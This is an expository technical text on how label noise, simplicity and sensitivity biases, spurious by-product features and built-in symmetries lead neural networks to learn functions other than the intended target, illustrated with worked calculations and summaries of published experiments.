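In the derivation, the noise-averaged target at a string z is a weighted sum of the labels of all strings, with more weight on those close to z. The labels of a random function are like coin tosses, so when n is large this sum is approximately normally distributed. Flipping one bit of z gives a new sum that puts weight on many of the same strings, so the two sums are correlated. Their correlation, ρ, is the fraction inside the arccos. By a standard formula, two normal variables with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This is the probability that the flip changes the best predictor's output, and multiplying it by n gives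 the sensitivity.

| Flip rate p | Correlation | Sensitivity of the best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50n |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.43n |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30n |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.13n |

A random target has a sensitivity of 0.50n at every noise rate, so the best predictor is simpler on average whenever there is noise. Peters and colleagues also checked every function of up to four bits and several million random functions of five to eight bits, and found none whose best predictor was more sensitive than the target. They do give an example of such a function, a weighted vote of six bits at p = 0.4.

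We can use the same approximation to estimate how often the two functions differ. For a random function of eight bits at p = 0.25, the target is right on 55% of noisy strings and the best predictor on about 56%, but the two agree on only about 80% of strings. A network that had learned the best predictor perfectly would therefore be about one percentage point more accurate than the target on noisy strings, but wrong on about a fifth of clean ones.

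### The loss or the architecture?

These results don't show that the transformer's preference for low sensitivity caused the failures. When the best predictor is more accurate on noisy data than the true function, minimizing the loss is enough to lead a model to it, as in the first section's two-bit AND example. The transformers did worse on functions with a larger difference in sensitivity, but those functions also tended to have a larger difference in noisy error. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the comparison.

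To separate the two causes, they looked for a target that has almost the same noisy error as its best predictor but a higher sensitivity. They restricted the search to the 512 functions of eight bits that depend only on how many of the bits are 1. They chose the one that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of the eight relevant bits are 1, and used it with p = 0.2.

Suppose the noisy string has two 1s. The target applied to this string gives 0, but the probability that the label is 1 is about 51.8%. The best predictor therefore outputs 1 here, and it agrees with the target on all other strings. Calculating the errors and sensitivities from these definitions gives:

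| | Target | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 when the number of 1s is | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Error on noisy strings | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Error on clean strings | 0% | 10.9% |
| Sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.63 |

Peters and colleagues call this a trap because a network could learn the target and lose almost no noisy accuracy, but a bias toward low sensitivity would lead it to learn the other function. They trained 19 networks of each type on 10,000 noisy examples. The transformers approached the noisy accuracy of the best predictor but mostly failed to learn the target, although a few runs came noticeably closer to the target than the rest.

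The LSTMs also failed, but by overfitting. Their accuracy on new noisy strings was no better than that of a lookup table of the training examples. Such a table does poorly because the same noisy string can come from different clean strings, which may have different labels. For a string that occurred once in training, the stored label matches the label the next time the string appears only about 54% of the time, compared with 62% for the best predictor. So the LSTMs' weaker preference for low sensitivity did not help them learn the target.

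### Rewarding sensitivity

If a preference for low sensitivity keeps transformers in the trap, an opposite preference should let them out. Peters and colleagues tested this by training transformers with

loss = (ordinary loss) − λ · (estimated sensitivity of the network),

where a positive λ makes more sensitive functions cheaper. With λ = 1, the transformers came much closer to the target. This worked only for a narrow range of λ, and finding that range may be impractical in a real task, where no clean data would be available to check the result.

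In the abstract, including the version on the conference site, Peters and colleagues wrongly describe the extra term as "penalizing high-sensitivity solutions". In the body of the paper, the formula has a minus sign, and they explain that the term penalizes low sensitivity. The experiment only makes sense that way, because the target is the more sensitive of the two functions.

Rewarding sensitivity did not work when the best predictor was clearly more accurate than the target. Peters and colleagues showed this with a majority of four bits among 30, at p = 0.32. They count a tie as 1, so the function outputs 1 whenever at least two of the four bits are 1. This happens on 11 of the 16 possible patterns, so the function is unbalanced, unlike a majority of an odd number of bits.

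At this noise rate, a string with a single 1 among the four relevant bits has the label 1 about 54% of the time. The best predictor is therefore OR, which outputs 0 only when all four bits are 0. OR errs on 29.8% of noisy strings and the target on 32.0%, slightly more than the 31.3% error from always answering 1. Transformers failed to learn the target for many values of λ. The LSTMs did better on this task than on the odd majorities, in that the best of them nearly matched the median transformer on noisy data, but they also learned the simpler function.

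The gap in noisy error is about 2.2 percentage points here and 0.4 in the trap. We can't tell from only two functions exactly where between those values a reward for sensitivity stops working.

### How strong is the evidence from the trap?

The trap isolates the architecture's preference better than the random functions do, but not completely. The best predictor's error on the noisy data is still 0.4 points lower than the correct function's, so a learner with no preference would make the same mistake as the transformers if it had unlimited data. But with 10,000 training examples, chance alone shifts the difference between the two functions' error rates by about 0.3 points. The training set therefore can't reliably distinguish them, and the architecture could strongly affect which one is learned.

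Peters and colleagues also kept the version of each network that had the highest noisy validation accuracy during training. Anyone with only noisy data would do the same, but this choice is another that selects for the best predictor rather than the target function.

The difference in sensitivity is also modest. The best predictor has a sensitivity of 2.63 and the target 3.5, although Peters and colleagues write that the best predictor is far less sensitive. For a random function of eight bits at p = 0.25, the difference in sensitivity between the function and its best predictor is typically larger, about 1.6.

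The success with λ shows that the network can represent the target, at least closely, and can learn it from noisy data with a suitable loss. The result doesn't show that the ordinary transformers failed because of their bias towards low sensitivity, since a strong enough push towards sensitive functions might have the same effect on a learner without that bias.

A better test would use a target that is *less* sensitive than its best predictor, again with nearly equal noisy errors. The loss would then favor the predictor while the architecture's preference favored the target, so a transformer that learned the target would be good evidence that the preference affected learning. The six-bit weighted vote is less sensitive than its best predictor, but Peters and colleagues report no training runs on it.

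The loss and the architecture's preference probably both contribute. The loss alone can explain the failures where the best predictor is clearly more accurate, and the architecture's preference probably matters most when the two functions are almost equally accurate.

### The target can still be recovered in principle

The network was trained to predict labels from noisy strings and does this about as well as possible, so judged by its loss, it isn't wrong. But the noisy data may still contain enough information to find the target.

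Averaging over the noise multiplies each product of k bits by (1 − 2p)ᵏ, which is never zero if p is below one half. Someone who knew p and the exact probability of each label given each noisy string could therefore recover the target by dividing by these factors. In the AND example at p = 0.25, the label is 1 with probability 42.2% for 111 and at most 14.1% for any other string. This difference disappears only when each probability is rounded to 0 or 1.

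A network's output is usually a probability, so a well-trained network's outputs could all round to 0 and still contain enough information to reconstruct AND. Peters and colleagues score the rounded answers and don't try to reconstruct AND from the probabilities.

The target is recoverable in theory, but for functions of many bits the correction would take so much data that the practical problem remains. In the trap, noise multiplies the product of all eight relevant bits by 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017. Dividing by this factor also magnifies sampling errors about 60 times, and offsetting that would take roughly 3,500 times as much data. For a product of three bits at the same noise rate, the factor is 0.216, and about 21 times as much data would be enough.

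### Other kinds and amounts of noise

Peters and colleagues studied only independent flips on uniformly random strings, and they say that the effects need fairly high noise rates, which natural datasets may not have. The limits that Weinberger and Shayevitz derived imply that how high the rate must be depends partly on how many bits the function uses. A function of three bits is guaranteed to be self-predicting up to p ≈ 0.206, but for functions of 50 bits the guarantee ends at about 0.014. At p = 0.03, hardly any function of 50 bits would be self-predicting.

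That comparison counts all functions equally, and most of them look random. Rules that people care about usually have more structure. Weinberger and Shayevitz proved that any function of degree k is self-predicting if p is at most 1/(2k²), however many bits it depends on. Any function of degree 3 is therefore self-predicting for p up to about 0.056.

If the bits flip independently but at different rates, products of more bits still tend to shrink more, so Peters and colleagues expect similar results. Correlated flips can have the opposite effect. If two bits always flip together, their product x₁x₂ doesn't change, while x₁ and x₂ each shrink when averaged over the noise. This can increase the relative weight of the higher-degree term, so the best predictor may be more sensitive than the target.

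Peters and colleagues also speculate that language models trained on text with errors could fail to learn exact rules such as modular arithmetic, and that pushing the training loss as low as possible might even make this worse. Their experiments don't test this. The transformers they trained on parity had a median of about 32,500 weights. Text also differs from random bit strings in nearly every relevant way. For example, the same rule often appears in many different contexts.

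Sensitivity may not be the best measure of simplicity for such models. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity has no natural extension to real-valued inputs and doesn't explain why modern language models seem to depend on only a few of their inputs. They propose noise stability instead. For functions with outputs ±1, Weinberger and Shayevitz define stability as the average of f(x)f(z), which equals 1 minus twice the error made by applying f to the noisy string. Stability therefore accounts for several flips at once, which matters here because at p = 0.25, an average of two in eight relevant bits are flipped.

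### Heavy noise in images

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, found a similar simplification in fully connected networks trained on small grayscale images of digits, clothing and Japanese characters. In the main experiments, they replaced each pixel with a random value with probability p, left the labels correct, and tested on clean images. Even at p = 0.8, where a person can hardly recognise the training images, the networks classified roughly 70% or more of the clean test images correctly on all three datasets, compared with 10% for guessing.

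They explain this with a calculation for infinitely wide networks. Near p = 1, the part of the output that distinguishes class i is proportional to

(1 − p) · Σₖ xₖ (mean of pixel k in class i − mean of pixel k over all images),

plus random fluctuations from the noise. The network therefore compares a new image with the average image of each class and chooses the class that fits best. This nearest-class-mean rule doesn't depend on the network's depth, on its activation function or on the exact distribution of the noise. In experiments with networks of finite width, chosen to match the assumptions of the calculation, the formula fitted the outputs closely at high noise, and deviations became noticeable when p fell below about 0.9.

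Weinberger and Shayevitz have a similar result for bits. As the flip probability p approaches one half, the target's lowest-degree terms determine the sign of its average over the random flips, unless those terms cancel. In an unbalanced function such as AND, the lowest-degree term is a constant, so the best predictor becomes constant. In many balanced functions, the lowest-degree terms are the single bits, so the best predictor becomes a weighted vote of the bits.

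How much this simplification reduces accuracy depends on the target. Average images of a 3 and a 7 look different, so comparing an image with the averages works fairly well. With parity, strings labelled 1 and strings labelled 0 have the same average, so a rule based on averages would do no better than guessing. The image result also concerns fully connected networks, whereas Peters and colleagues trained transformers. It covers noise so heavy that almost nothing of each training image remains.

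Tahmassebpur and colleagues also varied the noise in the test images. At each level of test noise, the networks did best when trained with about the same level of noise. Someone who needs accurate answers on clean inputs should therefore reduce the noise in the training inputs where possible.

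## A noisy cause and a clean by-product: which feature the network uses

In the experiments with flipped bits, every input was equally noisy. In most data, some inputs are noisier than others, and the cleanest may not be a cause of the label. A causal feature helps produce the label, while a by-product only accompanies it in the training data. Waterbirds, a widely used set of test images, combines birds from one collection with backgrounds from another, so that water birds mostly appear in front of water. The bird determines the label, and the background is a by-product. A network that relies on the water does well on images that follow this pattern but misclassifies a duck in a field.

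### Linear regression with two noisy inputs

Suppose the label y equals the cause, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The learner sees two inputs, a measurement of the cause and a by-product, each equal to y plus independent noise. The noise has variance 1 in the measurement and 0.25 in the by-product.

If the network uses only the measured cause, the best weight is the measurement's covariance with y divided by its variance, which is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The mean squared error is then 0.5. The noise has shrunk the weight from its true value of 1, an effect called attenuation. Noise of variance v multiplies the true weight by 1/(1 + v).

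With both inputs, whose noise variances are v₁ and v₂, the best weights are

weight on input i = (1/vᵢ) / (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

This gives a weight of 1/6 to the measured cause and 2/3 to the by-product, with a squared error of 1/6 ≈ 0.17. The by-product gets four times the weight because its noise has a quarter of the variance of the noise in the measured cause.

Now suppose the by-product becomes independent of the label but keeps its variance of 1.25. The error with the old weights is

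(5/6)² + (1/6)² · 1 + (2/3)² · 1.25 ≈ 1.28,

which is worse than the error of 1.0 from always predicting the mean. The measured cause alone gives 0.5 in both settings.

This result doesn't depend on the architecture. If all the variables are normally distributed, no other function of the two inputs has a lower training error than this weighted sum. Given enough data, any learner that can represent the sum and minimizes squared error will find it, so at least part of the problem comes from the loss.

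Measuring the cause more accurately helps, even if nobody knows which input is the by-product:

| Noise variance in the measured cause | Weight on cause | Weight on by-product | Training error | Error after the change | Error with cause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
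| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging 20 independent measurements of the cause would move us from the first row to the third.

Using the by-product can reduce the error on new cases. If it keeps its old relation to the label in a fraction r of those cases and is independent of the label in the rest, the error with the original weights is about 1.28 − 1.11r. This is lower than the error with the cause alone when r is above 0.7.

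### Features that predict the label equally well

To see what the architecture adds, we need data in which the loss doesn't favor either feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) introduces datasets in which several features each determine the label completely but differ in complexity, measured by the number of linear pieces needed to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, with one class on each side. In a "five-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four pieces.

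In one dataset, each input had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. To find out which a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values from other, randomly chosen examples. When they replaced all 49 slab features at once, the network still ranked every positive example above every negative one. Replacing only the linear feature reduced the ranking to chance. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

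They found the same with images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck. Four convolutional architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a method based on the networks' spectra finds networks that use the photographs in this task. These networks can therefore learn to use the photographs, but ordinary training doesn't lead them to do so.

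As with OR and XOR, relying on the digit is wrong only if the labels came from the other feature, the photograph.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, asked whether different architectures rely on the same feature. They trained networks on drawings of simple objects in which color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings in which these features predicted different labels. A fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer all relied most on color. The fully connected network and the transformer used almost nothing else, while ResNet20 also used the other features to some extent. With photographs of faces, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

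Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the order depends on the features rather than on the architecture. They suggest that rules with a short description occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training finds them more easily. They also found flatter minima around networks that used color than around networks that used orientation, similar to the flat minima Hahn and Rofin found for functions with low sensitivity. Architecture may still matter, since the three architectures that agreed may share a bias, and ResNet20 relied less exclusively on color. In the face experiment, none of the three features fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used something that nobody had labelled.

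A simple feature that only narrows down the answer can still mislead a network. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise cars, trucks, cats and dogs in photographs, each combined with a digit. The photograph determined the label, but in training the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats. When Du tested all combinations, the network classified 99.73% of the images with a 1 as cars or cats, and it classified 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats. The network had used the digit to rule out two classes and the photograph to choose between the other two.

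### Predictivity against ease of extraction

In these experiments the simple feature was as predictive as the complex one, or at least never misleading in training. Shah and colleagues also tested a less predictive simple feature. They made the linear feature uninformative in a tenth of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%. Each of the other features, now with seven slabs, still allowed 100% accuracy.

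Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers reached about 94% to 95% on test data, and replacing the slab features had almost no effect. A search over learning rates and other training settings didn't help, but the same networks reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature. The loss can't explain the networks' reliance on the linear feature because, unlike in the regression, it favors the complex features, at least with unlimited data. The networks reached 98% to 99.9% on training data, which suggests that they memorized many of the examples that couldn't be classified from the linear feature.

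Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off systematically in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They define a feature's *predictivity* as the fraction of examples in which its sign matches the label, and its *availability* as how easily a network can extract it. They varied availability mainly by amplification (multiplying a feature by a constant before mixing it into the input). They also passed a feature through several random nonlinear layers to make it harder to recover.

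Amplification is a useful test because it doesn't change how well the best rule can predict. In the regression, if we multiply the measured cause by ten, its best weight becomes ten times smaller and the predictions stay the same. If amplification changes which feature a network relies on, the change must come from the architecture or the training procedure.

Hermann and colleagues trained an eight-layer fully connected network on 3,200 examples with two features. One feature was 90% predictive. The other was amplified and no more predictive than the first. Because the features were correlated, even an optimal classifier would use both to some extent. The team therefore measured how much more the network relied on the amplified feature than that classifier would.

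When the features were equally predictive, the network relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on that feature even when the other was more predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues also compared activation functions, keeping the data and starting weights fixed. Linear networks were almost unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced a clear bias.

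They also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations, so that a larger μ means higher predictivity. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence, whereas in a linear network amplification doesn't favor either feature. For example, a feature with 85% predictivity has μ ≈ 1.04. If it is amplified twice as much as the causal feature in a ReLU network, the causal feature needs μ above 2.07, or about 98% predictivity, to have more influence.

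The derivation assumes little variation within each class and uses an approximation for ReLU. The difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity analysed. The formula therefore gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size. Hermann and colleagues call the bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, which is a stronger claim than this calculation supports.

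The effect does appear in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet18, a larger convolutional network, on images with a colored circle and a colored square. The network relied too much on the larger shape's color, even when the smaller shape's color was more predictive. With the Waterbirds dataset, they kept the bird 99% predictive and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the birds larger, removing parts of the background or turning it gray improved this accuracy.

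### Newer comparisons of architectures

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compared architectures directly by adding artificial shortcuts to four sets of images, including handwritten digits and clothing. Vision transformers relied on the shortcuts most, fully connected networks less, and convolutional networks least. This fits the earlier finding that ResNet20 relied less exclusively on color than the other two architectures did. Higher learning rates also increased the reliance on shortcuts, so the training settings contributed to the bias.

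*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on parity features. Each feature is the parity of about half the bits in a string, so it is harder to extract from longer strings. Its predictivity is the probability that it matches the label. Transformers did better with noisy features, while fully connected networks did better with complex ones and improved steadily with more data. If the same holds for other features, a transformer would do relatively well when the cause is simple but noisy and relatively badly when it is complex.

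We can't attribute all of this to the architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected network, and Paren chose the sizes so that some features would be easy and others hard for both networks to learn. Only the transformer was trained with weight decay and dropout, two methods for reducing overfitting, which may partly explain its tolerance of noise.

Paren also found that more data could make transformers worse. A transformer trained on 240,000 examples for 20,000 steps did worse than a smaller one trained on 8,000 examples for 10,000 steps. The larger transformer's accuracy on the training data was also low, so it had failed to fit the data, like the failed Game of Life networks, rather than learned a shortcut. Scaling the number of steps with the amount of data reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

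Comparisons among widely used image models are harder to interpret because the models also differ in how much data they were pretrained on. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore compares shortcut reliance within model families instead of ranking all the models together. It tests models on images in which object and texture disagree, and on images with one of the two suppressed. The second set helps because a model that follows texture when the two disagree may still recognise the object when the texture is suppressed.

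### Does the network still represent the cause?

A network may give the wrong answers and still represent the causal feature in its hidden layers. To use it, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed retraining only the last layer, on a small set of examples in which the by-product is uninformative. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) showed that this works well only if the cause is less noisy than the by-product.

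In their model, the noise is in the label rather than in the measurement of the cause. The label equals the cause plus noise of variance v₁, and the by-product equals the label plus noise of variance v₂. Label noise alone would leave the target as the best predictor, but here the by-product follows the noisy label, so it also contains information about the label's errors. The best weight on the cause is v₂/(v₁ + v₂), and the rest goes on the by-product. With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.25, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the same one-to-four ratio as in the regression.

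Retraining the last layer can fail because of these weights. Suppose a hidden unit computes 0.2 times the cause plus 0.8 times the by-product. The last layer can only rescale this sum. To give the cause its full weight of 1, it must multiply the unit by 5, which also gives the by-product, now pure noise, a weight of 4.

For a two-layer linear network, Ye and colleagues proved that if v₁ is smaller than v₂, the error after retraining approaches a limit of at most 1 + v₁/v₂ times the best possible error. If v₁ is much larger than v₂, it can be many times the best possible error.

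Ye and colleagues then tested this on Waterbirds with networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They flipped some of the labels but kept the background's disagreement with the recorded labels at 5%. They measured accuracy after retraining the last layer, on the background group where accuracy was lower. With no flipped labels, further training on Waterbirds raised this accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. With 10% flipped labels, the same training lowered it by 5.5 points. Training already lowered accuracy at 6% flipped labels, just above the background's 5%. So when the bird was the noisier feature, training on Waterbirds damaged useful features the network already had.

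The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, protects some of those features. Without using the labels, it first finds the main directions in which the pretrained network's features vary across the training images. It freezes these and trains the remaining features as usual. Finally, it retrains the last layer on data from the new setting. In the linear model, this reaches the lowest possible error if the cause lies in directions where the inputs vary more than the noise.

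The Waterbirds results, again for the group with the lower accuracy, were:

| Flipped labels | Ordinary training | Freeze then Train (a quarter of features frozen) | All features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

At 10%, freezing everything did slightly better than the proposed method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the original ImageNet training, and a network without good pretrained features may gain less. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the average improvement over ordinary training was only 0.3 points. When many Waterbirds labels were flipped, two methods that give extra weight to misclassified examples did much worse than ordinary training, presumably because many of those examples had the wrong label.

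Retraining the last layer can also fall short when the labels are clean. In Du's experiment with digits and photographs, retraining raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, whereas a network trained on the photographs alone reached 88%. The digit had narrowed down the label perfectly in training, and the last hidden layer seems to have lacked some of the information needed to tell the photographs apart.

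### When the causal feature wins

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the choice between features as a trade-off between two costs. They treat a network as if it minimized

L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per label that the rule costs compared with the best predictor. L depends on the learner, so this is where an architecture's bias enters.

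Suppose the causal rule is more complex than the by-product rule but predicts the training labels better. It then wins when

N > (extra description length of the causal rule) / (bits it saves per label).

If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per label, the network needs more than 20,000 examples to prefer it.

This could explain why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the slab features when the linear feature was noisy. If the linear feature is absent, learning a slab feature saves one bit per label. If the linear feature is present, only a tenth of the labels remain undecided, so learning a slab feature saves 0.1 bits per label. The network would need about ten times as much data to learn the slab feature, so a training set that is large enough without the linear feature may be too small with it. In Du's experiment, the digit left two possible classes for every image,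 so the photograph still saved a full bit per label, and the network learned to use it.

With enough data, the network will switch from the causal rule to a more complex rule that also uses by-products, if that rule predicts the training labels better. It then uses the causal rule only when the amount of data is between a lower and an upper limit. Marty and colleagues tested this with images of digits, where the label depended on whether the digit was below or above 5. The digit's color was a simple by-product, and a watermark was a complex one. The watermark came from one of several sets of random patterns, depending on the source of the image. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched features in the order that the theory predicts.

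In the regression example, the by-product is no more complex than the cause and predicts the label better, so no amount of similar data would lead the learner to use the cause alone. Measuring the cause with less noise helps, as does training on data from settings in which the by-product is less reliable. If the by-product is independent of the label in half of the training examples, the best weights become 4/9 for the cause and 2/9 for the by-product. If the by-product later becomes independent of the label in every example, the error is 0.57, close to the 0.5 from using the cause alone, instead of 1.28.

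That improvement assumes that the input doesn't reveal which setting an example came from. If something like a watermark does reveal the setting, the best predictor relies on the by-product where it is reliable and ignores it elsewhere. A network with enough data may learn this more complicated rule, which can fail in a setting missing from the training data.

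## Networks built with a symmetry that the task lacks

In most of the cases so far, the network could represent the right rule, but the loss or the training procedure led it to learn a different one. A built-in symmetry is a hard constraint, so it can prevent the network from representing the right rule. Whether it does depends on the task and on which inputs occur in the data.

### How a network enforces a symmetry

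A symmetry here means a set of transformations, such as the four quarter-turns of an image. The set has to include the reverse of each transformation and the combination of any two (mathematicians call this a group). An equivariant network gets its symmetry from layers that share weights. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

output 1 = a·x₁ + b·x₂
output 2 = c·x₁ + d·x₂

Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs only if a equals d and b equals c, which leaves two free weights instead of four. Applying the same activation function to both outputs preserves this property, as does stacking several such layers. Adding the two final outputs makes the network invariant to swapping the inputs.

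For quarter-turns of an image, the network applies every filter in four orientations. Turning the image turns the response maps and changes which orientation produces which map, and averaging over all positions and orientations removes the difference. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, give the general condition on a filter K:

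K(gy) = ρ_out(g) K(y) ρ_in(g)⁻¹.

Here g is a transformation, y is a position in the filter, and the two ρ's describe how g acts on the layer's inputs and outputs. The weights at one position therefore determine the weights at every position g can map it to.

If the task has the symmetry, each example also provides information about its transformed copies. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, calculate how much building in the symmetry helps linear regression when the target is invariant and there are more examples than features. With n examples, d features and label noise of variance σ², the expected error on new data, excluding the noise itself, is σ²d/(n − d − 1). Restricting the regression to the d₀ invariant features reduces this to σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1). With 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant ones, the error falls from 1.02σ² to 0.11σ².

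### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three ways in which a network's symmetry can relate to the data. For an input x that occurs in the data and a transformation g, the symmetry is

- *correct* if the transformed input also occurs and has the label that the symmetry requires,
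- *incorrect* if the transformed input occurs but has a different label,
- *extrinsic* if the transformed input never occurs.

The same symmetry can be correct, incorrect or extrinsic for different inputs in one dataset. If a digit classifier is invariant to half-turns, the symmetry is correct for 0, incorrect for 6 (which becomes a 9) and extrinsic for 4, because upside-down 4s don't occur in the dataset.

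The same network and target can fall into different categories depending on the data. For example, the first section's network adds its two input bits, although the target is the first bit. If 01 and 10 both occur, the symmetry is incorrect, and any held-out test will reveal the errors. If only 01 occurs, the symmetry is extrinsic for that input, and the error stays hidden until 10 appears.

### The error that an incorrect symmetry makes unavoidable

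An orbit is the set of inputs that the transformations turn into one another. An invariant classifier gives the whole orbit one label. The best it can do is choose the label with the highest total probability in that orbit, which leaves it wrong on the rest. Adding up these losses gives the bound that Wang and colleagues proved in 2023:

error ≥ Σ over orbits [ P(orbit) − maxᵧ P(orbit and label y) ].

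The bound holds because the total error is a sum over orbits, and within each orbit no single label gives a lower error than the most common one. The bound is tight, since a flexible enough invariant network can assign each orbit its most common label.

Suppose 12% of images are sixes, 8% are nines, and every six is a rotated nine and vice versa. If sixes are at least as common as nines among the rotated copies of each of these images, the most accurate rotation-invariant classifier labels them all "six" and misclassifies the nines, which are 8% of all images. More data or longer training can't reduce this error, because no setting of the network's weights produces the correct labels for both digits.

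The totals alone don't determine the bound. For example, suppose that in one style of digit, sixes make up 10% of all images and nines make up 2%, while in another style, sixes make up 2% and nines 6%. The classifier could then answer "six" for the first style and "nine" for the second, and err on only 4% of images.

For numerical outputs, the network minimizes squared error by outputting the average target value for each orbit. The squared error it cannot avoid is the variance of the target within the orbit. If all four two-bit inputs are equally likely and the target is the first bit, the network that adds up its bits misclassifies at least 25% of inputs, because it gives 01 and 10 the same output. Its best numerical output for those two inputs is ½, which gives a mean squared error of 0.125 over all four.

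A half-turn-invariant classifier can do no better than an ordinary classifier that receives each image upside down with probability one half. The constraint also affects the network's confidence. In the example with 12% and 8%, if the proportions are the same in every orbit, a well-calibrated invariant network would give every six and nine a 60% probability of being a six. These probabilities would make the images look ambiguous, although their orientation fully determines the label. In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on calibration errors and discuss how a mismatched symmetry can make a network's limitation look like randomness in the data.

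### How well the bound predicts real errors

In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues used printed digits to train a network that was invariant to quarter-turns and mirror images. Sixes and nines made up a fifth of the data, so the bound on the error was 10%. The invariant network's accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. The invariant network classified 63% of the sixes and 76% of the nines correctly, while the ordinary network classified about 95% and 96% correctly.

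The accuracy of 92.5% seems to exceed the bound of 90%. Wang and colleagues suggest that in some fonts a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6. In those fonts the symmetry is extrinsic rather than incorrect, and the network can learn the difference. A rotated 9 differs more from a 6 in handwriting, and the invariant network correctly classified 94% of handwritten sixes and 95% of handwritten nines. It correctly classified only 91.8% of handwritten twos, compared with 98.6% for the ordinary network, because a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

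The bound was more accurate when the experimenters controlled the symmetry exactly. In one simulation, a robot had to either stack two objects or do a sorting task, pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The network's symmetry required that mirroring the scene also mirror the action, which is correct for stacking but incorrect for sorting. If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking, the highest possible success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to this bound.

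In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues tested a similar limit with pairs of images of three toy ducks. In the second image, all the ducks had turned by some multiple of 45°, and the network had to predict the angle. The researchers then reversed the sign of the correct angle whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. This made rotation invariance incorrect, because turning the whole scene can change which duck is on the left. Two of the eight angles, 0° and 180°, stay the same when the sign changes. For the other six, half of the rotated versions of each scene have the opposite label, but an invariant network gives them all the same answer, so it can be right on only half. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and the results matched this limit.

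### An extrinsic symmetry can help

If the transformed inputs never occur, no orbit contains conflicting labels, and the network can match the target on all the inputs that do occur. The symmetry then affects how easily training finds a function that fits those inputs and what that function outputs on other inputs.

The duck experiment also tested this case. When the ducks are seen from directly above, turning them is the same as turning the picture, so the symmetry is correct. Wang and colleagues broke this match in several ways, such as by using an oblique view, so that a turned picture looked like nothing in the dataset. In every such extrinsic case, the rotation-invariant network did better than a convolutional network with about as many weights, especially when training data were scarce. The convolutional network did nearly as well when the researchers also trained it on turned copies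 of the pictures.

An equivariant controller also learned better than all four alternatives in five simulated robot tasks filmed by a tilted camera. Its performance fell as the camera was lowered, most clearly between 30° and 15° above the horizontal. This suggests that an extrinsic symmetry can help because turning the picture approximates turning the objects, which is a symmetry the task does have. The approximation gets worse as the camera moves away from the vertical.

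### An extrinsic symmetry can also harm

An extrinsic symmetry can instead remove the easiest way to solve the task. Suppose each input has three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1, and a dataset contains only four of the eight possible inputs. In these four, x₃ and the label are both +1 when x₁ and x₂ are equal, and both −1 when they differ.

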